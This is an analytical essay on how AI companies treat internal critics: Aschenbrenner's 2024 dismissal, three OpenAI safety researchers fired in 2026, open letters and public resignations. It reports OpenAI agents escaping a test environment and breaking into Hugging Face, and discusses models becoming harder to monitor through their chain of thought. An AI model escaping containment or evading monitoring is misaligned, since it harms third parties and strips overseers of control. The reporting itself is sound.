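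A general duty to protect "sensitive information" gives employees little guidance, because almost everything people discuss inside an AI company is sensitive to some degree. For a dismissal to be fair, the employee must have been able to tell in advance that the company did not allow her to send that document to that person through that app. If her managers knowingly allowed similar exchanges, it looks suspicious when they later interpret the duty strictly.

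A specific reason for dismissal gives the employee something to answer. She can check the claim that she sent a certain file to a certain person in June, but she can do very little with the claim that her managers no longer trust her. When the reason is vague, nobody outside the company can tell whether the accusation is true. Vagueness doesn't prove a bad motive, since an employer that expects a lawsuit has good reason to put as little as possible on paper.

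Equal treatment is probably the most informative test and the hardest for outsiders to apply. Suppose ten researchers send redacted drafts to friends at other institutes, and the company dismisses only the one who has complained to the board. She broke a rule, but so did the nine who kept their jobs, so the breach alone doesn't explain her dismissal. It also matters whom the company investigated, because investigators who read only the critic's messages won't find anyone else's breaches.

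A dismissal soon after an employee complains suggests retaliation, while one soon after the organisation discovers a leak suggests it was enforcing its confidentiality rules. Timing is weak evidence of motive when the complaint and the discovery fall within the same few weeks, and a manager can hide a motive by delaying the dismissal.

Employers often add details to an explanation as a dispute goes on, which is harmless if the new details fit the old ones. An employer is harder to believe when it drops its first reason after the employee has answered it and then gives another.

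### Leopold Aschenbrenner, April 2024

In April 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Izmailov had been on the same team before moving to other work.

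Aschenbrenner may already have been out of favour. Silicon described him as an ally of Sutskever, who reportedly played a key role in the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* noted that Aschenbrenner also appears not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return.

Aschenbrenner gave his own account in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models or main research secrets. He showed it to colleagues and some of the company's leaders, who mostly found it helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to some board members. He said this displeased the company's leaders, and that human resources gave him a formal warning for it.

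The alleged leak was a different document. Aschenbrenner said he had written down ideas about the safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI and sent them to three outside researchers for comment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* likewise summarises his defence as a claim that he shared only a benign brainstorming document. He told Patel he had checked the document for anything sensitive and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

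He also said OpenAI had told him that the security memo was the reason it dismissed him for this rather than giving him another warning. That July, an OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

If a manager did tell Aschenbrenner that the memo was the deciding factor in his dismissal, OpenAI retaliated against him, even if sharing the draft with outside researchers also broke a rule. Sending the memo to the board was whistleblowing, because the directors could act on the danger he described. Asking outsiders to comment on the draft was not, so OpenAI could punish him for that without admitting any objection to the memo. His claim is unusually precise, but it remains an allegation because the main evidence for what OpenAI told him is his own recollection,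 and the company denies it.

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him a specific reason for his dismissal. He could name the document, its readers and the line at issue, so outsiders can judge whether a planning date was much of a secret. The blogger thezvi, who finds Aschenbrenner's claim that the reason was a pretext credible, wrote that this precision made OpenAI look worse.

His account is weaker on whether OpenAI treated him like other employees. Aschenbrenner said it was normal there to share safety ideas with outside researchers for feedback, but he gave no example that an outsider could check. If Izmailov, the obvious comparison, leaked something and had never complained to the board, then leaking alone may have been enough to get a researcher fired, but too little is known about his case to say. Aschenbrenner also said that investigators found the draft while searching his messages and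 files, some time after the warning about the memo. The company may have had good reason to search them, but if it did so because of the memo, even a real breach would be a poor explanation for his dismissal.

### Three researchers and the monitoring of AI's reasoning

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed them in the autumn of 2026. Much of their work concerned reasoning models, which write out their working, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it for signs that a model is about to cheat or get around a safeguard. In 2025, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that AI companies should preserve people's ability to monitor models this way. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

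At OpenAI, Korbak helped investigate why the company's newest models, known as the Astra class, had become harder to monitor. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, tested whether models pursued goals their makers did not intend. Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute and helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave these descriptions in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter they published after losing their jobs.

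The three were open about their opinions. thezvi quotes posts in which Wang called it dangerous to speed towards AI that improves itself, and Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang came closest to criticising the mission itself, because she thought AI development as a whole was moving too fast. But in their letter, the three said that OpenAI's mission had been central to their lives, and they asked for a safer way of pursuing it.

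The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account of what happened next, which also appeared in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

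By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he sent it to Greenblatt, without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was investigating an attack by its own AI agents. In July, hundreds of them had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR conduct a limited outside investigation and made Korbak its main technical contact. Balesni also worked on the investigation. Korbak said he had warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

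METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the records of the agents' actions. He was now both an outside campaigner on model design and an investigator OpenAI had agreed to work with. Korbak's job could therefore include messaging him about the agents, although messaging him about Astra's design could be a serious breach.

### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too was worried about a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI told its staff that it was investigating a leak.

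OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically after a certain time. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

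A week later, OpenAI summoned them to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal gives the date as 1 October, the day The Wall Street Journal broke the story. Other accounts give only the week. OpenAI did not name the researchers at first. According to Common Dreams, a spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that three people "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

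The table combines the researchers' accounts of what OpenAI told each of them with the company's later comments to The Wall Street Journal.

| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's later comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had broken trust by communicating with METR, a third party, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but the use of it was not the sole reason |
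| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked secrets | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The same comment about Signal |
| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting; she had asked it to end the access, and she opened one sensitive email by mistake | The company had no problem with the access itself |

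On 8 October, the three published their letter to OpenAI's safety committees and Mission Advisory Council. They said they did not know who had leaked the details about Astra, and that the article had harmed their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Wang said she had opened the executive's email by mistake, because IT staff had failed to remove her access and the executive's messages appeared mixed in with her own. She said she had told the executive within minutes. The three also mentioned a rumour about a "shared board-level memo", which they believed was based on a mistake. Nobody had raised it with them, so they had not been able to respond.

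They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In a post the same day, Korbak said he believed OpenAI had dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor AI agents. Balesni wrote that the researchers had put safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

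OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. It said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, and had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also praised their willingness to challenge ideas, said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and agreed with them that the whole industry had to keep models monitorable. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

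### Whether a clear rule existed

OpenAI says its policies were clear, but the three researchers say the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work. The two sides may be talking about different rules. OpenAI surely had a long-standing ban on revealing how its models work. But the researchers say it had never run an investigation like this one, and it may not have decided which app its staff should use to talk to the investigators.

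The company's best argument is that a competitor who learned Astra's design could use it without paying for the research, and OpenAI could never make it secret again. Anthropic was similarly cautious when it agreed to give METR staff access much like an employee's. It told its own employees not to share model architectures with them, because of the high risk of leaks. OpenAI also had reason to worry about spies. The Free Press Journal noted that, a few weeks before the dismissals, a man had been arrested on suspicion of bugging the company's meeting rooms.

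Disappearing messages make it hard for an employer to investigate a suspected leak. If an employee's conversation with a suspected leaker has been partly deleted, an investigator cannot confirm that it was innocent, and the company may reasonably stop trusting the employee with its secrets even though it has proved nothing. Korbak replied that people throughout Silicon Valley consider automatic deletion a basic security precaution, and it does protect a conversation from anyone who later steals the phone. A company that wants its staff to keep a record has to tell them so beforehand. OpenAI said that it had not approved Signal, which is weaker than saying that it had forbidden it.

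Korbak's best argument is that OpenAI appointed him to deal with METR. He could not help outside investigators without giving them information, and METR had brought Greenblatt in for this investigation. Some of his conversations with Greenblatt took place on OpenAI's internal messaging system, where the company could read them. His role required him to talk to METR often and frankly, though OpenAI may have evidence that he went beyond it.

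Balesni's case is slightly weaker because he was promoting a proposal, and permission to discuss a proposal with someone does not necessarily cover sending him a version of it. He also relied at least partly on his own judgement of what was secret when he edited the text. In his favour, the three say that he kept his managers informed throughout. A director and a senior executive knew about the proposal and, by his account, senior people supported the work. Any of them who were worried about the contact with Greenblatt had an opportunity to say so.

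*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. This could mean its computer systems, so the case may not be about model designs. Someone investigating how AI agents escaped from a test environment would want to know how that environment was built. If this was the information at issue, Korbak's defence that he was doing his job is stronger.

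### The missing written reason

The three told The Wall Street Journal that they had never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. Korbak added that OpenAI gave him no details of what he had said or when. thezvi observed that OpenAI's reply of 9 October left unclear whether the company had told the three about the further breach of trust it mentioned.

OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a reasonable policy. Thezvi, who is otherwise sceptical of the company, accepts that there could be legal, ethical and practical obstacles to saying more. A public accusation might lead to a defamation claim, and describing exactly what secret was mishandled might reveal it.

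None of this explains why OpenAI would not inform the three themselves. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not. A private letter naming the documents and dates would have exposed nobody. OpenAI may have feared that they would use such a letter in court, but in that case it stayed silent to protect itself, not the employees' privacy. It could also have published the policies it called clear, perhaps with security details removed, since a policy contains no personal information.

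OpenAI did not name a rule, document, message or recipient in its public statements. The researchers also attached little evidence to their letter. It does not include the policies they say they followed, the version of the proposal that Balesni sent, or the authorisation he says he received. The researchers may no longer have these documents, and publishing internal ones could breach the obligations they say they kept. Some of the Signal messages may no longer exist.

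### Comparable conduct, timing and shifting details

OpenAI's own files probably contain the best evidence of whether it treated employees equally, because its investigators also interviewed other employees. If some of them had also used Signal to talk to Greenblatt or METR and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain the difference. If it disciplined everyone who had done so, its case would be much stronger. The public accounts do not include what happened to the other employees.

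Some facts count against the claim that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers simply for criticising it. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition for slower AI development, so the company is unlikely to have dismissed Wang for her signature alone. It also put Korbak in a sensitive post although he had been complaining openly. OpenAI may have tolerated criticism until the critics began working closely with outsiders. That would fit what the three say about their dismissals, but it would also fit a company that tolerates criticism and punishes leaks.

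The dates do little to explain the dismissals. OpenAI dismissed the three about a month after the article on Astra and a week after examining their phones, as one would expect at the end of a leak inquiry. But the dismissals also came just over a month after METR published its embarrassing findings about the Hugging Face attack, and less than three weeks after Altman promised to let outside evaluators into the company.

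OpenAI has said from the start that the three mishandled sensitive information, but the details have changed. People familiar with the matter first described the offence as sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI then said the offence went further, without saying how. For Korbak and Balesni, these accounts could be successive parts of one explanation.

Wang's case is harder to reconcile with what OpenAI has said. Wang says the company told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email, but its spokeswoman later said the access itself was not a problem. OpenAI might have objected to how she used what she read, but Wang says she shared it with nobody and reported the mistake at once. OpenAI also said in a statement that it would "continue to be extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Unless it has evidence that she acted in bad faith,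 the reason it gave her looks too weak to explain a dismissal.

The evidence does not show that OpenAI's stated reasons were a pretext for any of the three dismissals, but it gives outsiders little reason to accept the company's explanation on trust. According to thezvi, most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of the company's record, while people at OpenAI offered no comment. That record is relevant because a company that had misled former staff about their equity, for example, would be less believable the next time it gave an assurance, but it is not evidence of what was on the three researchers' phones.

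Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said after the first report that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. That description doesn't fit the researchers' own account very well. They say they told outsiders nothing confidential, and whistleblowing in Near and Miceli's sense requires revealing something hidden. They had certainly voiced dissent internally, though, and dismissing them for that would be retaliation whether or not it was legal. Charlie Bullock of the legal policy group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that protected disclosures to a private safety organisation and thought there probably should not be one. He added that this did not make the dismissals right.

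### Congress, California and the new assessors

The dispute quickly became part of a wider argument about whether governments should let AI companies regulate themselves. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argued that the dismissals exposed the risks of self-regulation.

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, information needed to test whether it treated employees equally. They asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who shared safety information. The letter set a deadline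 of 13 November for answers to 11 sets of questions, though a letter of this kind cannot compel a company to reply.

The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin does not identify the two employees, and there is no public evidence that they were among the three OpenAI dismissed. The report is relevant because it describes leaders setting aside an earlier safety warning, apparently without punishing anyone for raising it.

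California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed an internal culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance, so a court could decide the case without ruling on why the researchers lost their jobs. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If that is true, OpenAI's reluctance to share information extends well beyond personnel matters. No lawsuit by the three researchers had come to light by late November.

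Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it did not end the relationship. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Apollo Research, Balesni's former employer, was another.

The terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI are the closest thing so far to a public rule on how OpenAI's staff may deal with outsiders. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. OpenAI said that assessors could ask to speak to people it had not yet approved. Apollo also cannot publish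 what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

This rule is clearer than any guidance Korbak says he had, and employees on the approved list can now talk to Apollo without guessing whether they're allowed to. It helps much less when an employee isn't on the list and her concern is about the managers who wrote it. She can still approach the assessors, but they would have to tell OpenAI before discussing the matter with her in any depth.

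## Criticism that leaders allowed: open letters, staff debate and public resignations

Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, had signed an open letter that July about controlling the pace of AI development, as had OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. During 2026, employees of both companies warned publicly, often under their own names, that AI might kill everyone, and their leaders often agreed. This suggests that the leaders were not trying to suppress all criticism.

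### "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Its signatories wrote that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control them. They added that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody had the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

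The staff had asked only for the means to slow AI down later, but Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that they had urged the government to slow it down. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the limited request had made the letter easier to sign, since people could support it without believing it was time to slow down. In their comments, the signatories disagreed widely about how urgent a slowdown was. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.

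A copy of the list made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, of whom Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 a few days later. On the first day, 867 people gave their names, whereas the current OpenAI employees who signed "A Right to Warn" had stayed anonymous. But the signatories of that earlier letter were making demands of their own employers, while those of the 2026 letter were making a request to a government. This may explain the difference better than any fall in employees' fear.

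The other 267 signatories, nearly a quarter of the total, withheld their names. Many worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed, so fear of him is an unlikely explanation. They may have worried about a future employer or public attention.

The two companies that employed most of the signatories endorsed the letter. In a statement that thezvi reproduced, OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to help develop the tools to do so. Anthropic told CNN it was glad to see broad agreement that such tools are needed. Meta declined to comment, although its AI division's chief scientist had signed, and Google did not immediately respond.

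*Pacing the Frontier* is strong evidence that staff could publicly describe AI as dangerous, but weaker evidence that they could criticise their own company, because signing a letter alongside one's chief executive is not an act of defiance. A few employees did criticise their company in the comments. Swante Scholz of Google wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

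### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had resigned that February with a public letter. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes him, without naming him, as a researcher who left to pursue poetry and warned that the world was in danger.

In his letter, Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and within the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he gave no example. The remark could refer to a broken safety commitment or to the compromises people make in any job, and it left Anthropic's leaders with no specific decision to defend. No penalty for the letter is publicly known. But the criticism was so general that the case reveals little about how Anthropic would treat someone who made a specific accusation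 against its leaders.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* dates the move to May, while International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* dates it to July. Either way, he spent only a few months at Anthropic. He chose the company for its reputation on safety and signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an employee.

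According to Mint, Coxon shared his concerns with his bosses and considered moving to a safety role, but decided that even safety work at Anthropic would make him "complicit in the race". His bosses' answer is not public. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned and was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build an AI that could improve itself.

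Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic on different grounds. In the posts quoted in Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he said that people at OpenAI might not have fully taken in the danger. He thought Anthropic's staff understood it well but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. He called that choice a "hubristic gamble". He was rejecting the argument Anthropic's leaders use to justify the company's existence, which makes him a critic of its mission. He also thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's abilities, and urged researchers at other companies to press for different conditions.

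Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that Coxon had not called the companies' safety work fake. According to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon considered Anthropic's efforts genuine but thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. The press accounts of his posts mention no leaked document, failed test or broken rule. He came closest to revealing something hidden when he claimed that many executives and senior researchers expressed more fear in private than to reporters. Axios called him a whistleblower, but apart from his claim about private fears, he mostly made an argument about facts that were already public.

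Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* for Axios. This was not necessarily a punishment for speaking, because people who leave a company within months of joining often lose shares they have not yet earned. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had to risk pay he had already earned to keep his right to criticise OpenAI. Coxon met him before resigning, and Kokotajlo told him that leaving was the right decision.

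### How Anthropic and its staff replied

Anthropic did not immediately answer reporters' questions about Coxon. Two days later, a spokesperson said the company was interested in working with the rest of the industry on the pace of releasing new AI tools, according to CNA's *Altman tells staff OpenAI is open to slowing AI development*. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must improve AI models more slowly. Paddo described the essay as a plan to keep building.

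Some of Coxon's colleagues had already backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI pursue its designers' goals, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that one was not clearly on the way. He considered the risk from current models low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior people at AI companies tended to be more concerned.

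Hubinger's post is the best evidence that Anthropic tolerated pointed criticism. While his employer was preparing to sell shares to the public, he said it had not solved the problem it was founded to solve. There are no reports that the company punished him. However, he did not say that Anthropic should stop, and he vouched for its good intentions.

Within days, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google also resigned and spoke out about the speed of development, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*. Engels told NBC News that there were "no adults in the room".

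### Coxon's testimony

In a television interview on 13 September, Coxon said the people running the AI companies were "completely genuine" and would like to slow down. He suggested that Congress let them regulate themselves while it worked on longer-term rules.

Jacob Coxon testified before the New York City Council on 5 October, at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reported that he said nobody yet knew how to control any AI system, and that development of the most advanced models had to slow down. He thought an emergency "kill switch" might help for a while but would not be enough. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reported that he also called the companies "extremely reckless" and thought humanity more likely than not to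 lose control of AI on its current path. These statements are harsher than the interview but don't contradict it, because leaders who sincerely want to slow down may still be running a reckless race.

Anthropic sent the head of its risk-testing team to the same hearing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. When council members asked about the recent dismissals at OpenAI, its representative, Morgan Dwyer, said she had not been involved and did not know whether the researchers had been fired for sharing information. She said OpenAI's internal policies protected employees who report safety concerns. That answer would not reassure an employee who thinks the company should not be building its next model at all.

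### Staff meetings and organising across companies

In the week of Coxon's resignation, Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might slow its development, perhaps together with other AI developers, though some of those developers might refuse. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times, attributes this to several people familiar with the meeting. Two people who attended told The New York Times that he also hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Altman had already said in a July podcast that the industry might have to pace development.

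At Anthropic, an employee wrote in a staff group chat that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying". Another thought it was good that he had made the group's discussion public. Isaac and Conger reported that The New York Times had seen the chat in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*. A longer version in The Irish Times draws on interviews with a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Many of their colleagues were organising at private dinners and in encrypted chats. Six people said that staff were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. This internal dissent concerned what their own companies should do, and it went further than *Pacing the Frontier*.

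One of the groups that emerged was the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. According to The Irish Times, it started as an informal side project whose organisers wanted better safeguards and a way for employees to act together when a company strayed from its safety promises. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon resigned. She wrote that employees might be wondering whether to leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask how to use their leverage. A company can fairly easily replace one employee who objects alone, but would struggle to replace a whole research team. It is not publicly known how many people joined the coalition or whether any company negotiated with it.

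Employees had previously organised over more specific demands. In 2018, Google staff campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Andrias's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* presents this as proof that collective action can work. In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse all classified military work. Earlier that year, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI systems, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Google could drop Project Maven and continue the rest of its business, but a company that accepted Coxon's argument would have to stop its main work.

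### Being allowed to speak and being heeded

Anthropic justifies its existence by the danger that AI might cause a catastrophe, so an employee who warns of that danger is repeating one of the organisation's main beliefs, and leaders who allow it are not tolerating criticism of the mission. The harder test would be whether an employee could publicly say that Anthropic should stop developing more powerful models, even if its competitors continue, and still keep the same projects and prospects. Hubinger came close to making that demand publicly but stopped short of it. Coxon raised his concerns internally but made his public case only after leaving.

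The open criticism may reflect a healthy culture. Hundreds of people gave their names, managers agreed with much of what they said, and Coxon, who had no reason to flatter his former bosses, believed they were sincere. Connor Leahy, US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told The New York Times that people had long kept quiet because they feared seeming too alarmist or extreme. If he is right, much of the earlier silence came from people worrying about their reputations, not from anything leaders had done.

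A more sceptical view is that this kind of criticism does leaders little harm. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that sceptics see companies' own warnings as a way of making their products seem all-powerful, although Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. Leaders can also agree that everyone should slow down while arguing that no company can realistically do so alone. Anthropic made a version of this argument in February 2026, when it removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks. It said that less cautious rivals would dominate if it paused by itself. The argument may well be correct, but it lets a company agree with almost everything a critic says without changing what it does.

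The sceptical view probably understates how much such criticism can harm the companies. Coxon's posts had 169 million views within days, by paddo's count, and politicians of both parties responded by calling for investigations or new laws while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares. But retaliating against such a visible critic would have brought the companies even more attention, so their restraint isn't evidence of how they would treat an unknown one.

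It is also hard to find decisions that changed because of the criticism. OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks in August, before Coxon resigned, to strengthen its defences after the Hugging Face attack. Amodei's essay came four days after Coxon's posts, but he had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Executives at both companies also feared that an agreement among competitors to slow down might break antitrust law, according to two people who spoke to The New York Times. Without records of the executives' discussions, outsiders can't tell how much the staff's objections mattered compared with these other pressures.

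Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, criticised Anthropic for privately promoting a federal bill it had drafted, which would have made it very hard for the government to halt dangerous AI training. The Commerce Secretary would have had to prove to a single court that a risk was imminent, and any order would have expired after 45 days. The bill would also have overridden several state AI laws. After fierce criticism online, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, and the company promised to rewrite the part about state laws. By Wiblin's account, however, it offered only to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not stop a company from training or using a model. He urged Anthropic's employees to keep objecting, because he thought AI companies feared losing staff who came to see them as the bad guys.

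## What restraint does to an organisation's judgement of its own work

Staff who object put pressure on their leaders but also give them information. A leader who discourages objections loses some of that information, even if she breaks no promise and punishes nobody. Her organisation may then keep following a plan that many of its staff no longer believe in.

### How restraint distorts judgement

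Suppose a director asks a meeting whether anyone sees a problem with the research plan. Four people do, but each expects to be alone and says nothing. The director concludes that everyone agrees, and each of the four concludes that everyone else does. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, describes mistaking silence for agreement as a feature of groupthink, in which the wish to agree crowds out careful judgement.

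Restraint also affects who stays. Imagine an institute of 20 people, five of whom doubt its mission. Four of them resign, and the director replaces them with people who share her views. The proportion of doubters has fallen from 25% to 5% without anyone changing their mind. A director who looks only at the current staff may think her arguments persuaded the doubters. Recruitment can have the same effect without ill intent, because people who find an institute's main forecast absurd seldom apply to work there.

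Outsiders could correct some of these errors, but when they can't see the work, only people whose careers depend on it can check it. Taylor complained in 2021 that people justified what they did as helping MIRI without being able to check how useful its work was. She compared this to a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and so have no reason to pay more for a good one.

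Outsiders may lack this information for reasons other than secrecy about dangerous results. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked for a list of the institute's outputs and budgets over several years. A MIRI employee replied that the institute published no exhaustive list because it wanted to be free to try unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. The employee said that fear of speeding up AI was not the reason. The employee later added that MIRI's staff seemed "pretty calibrated" about their projects' chances, meaning that their estimates matched how often projects succeeded. A donor would need to see the estimates and the results to check whether this is true.

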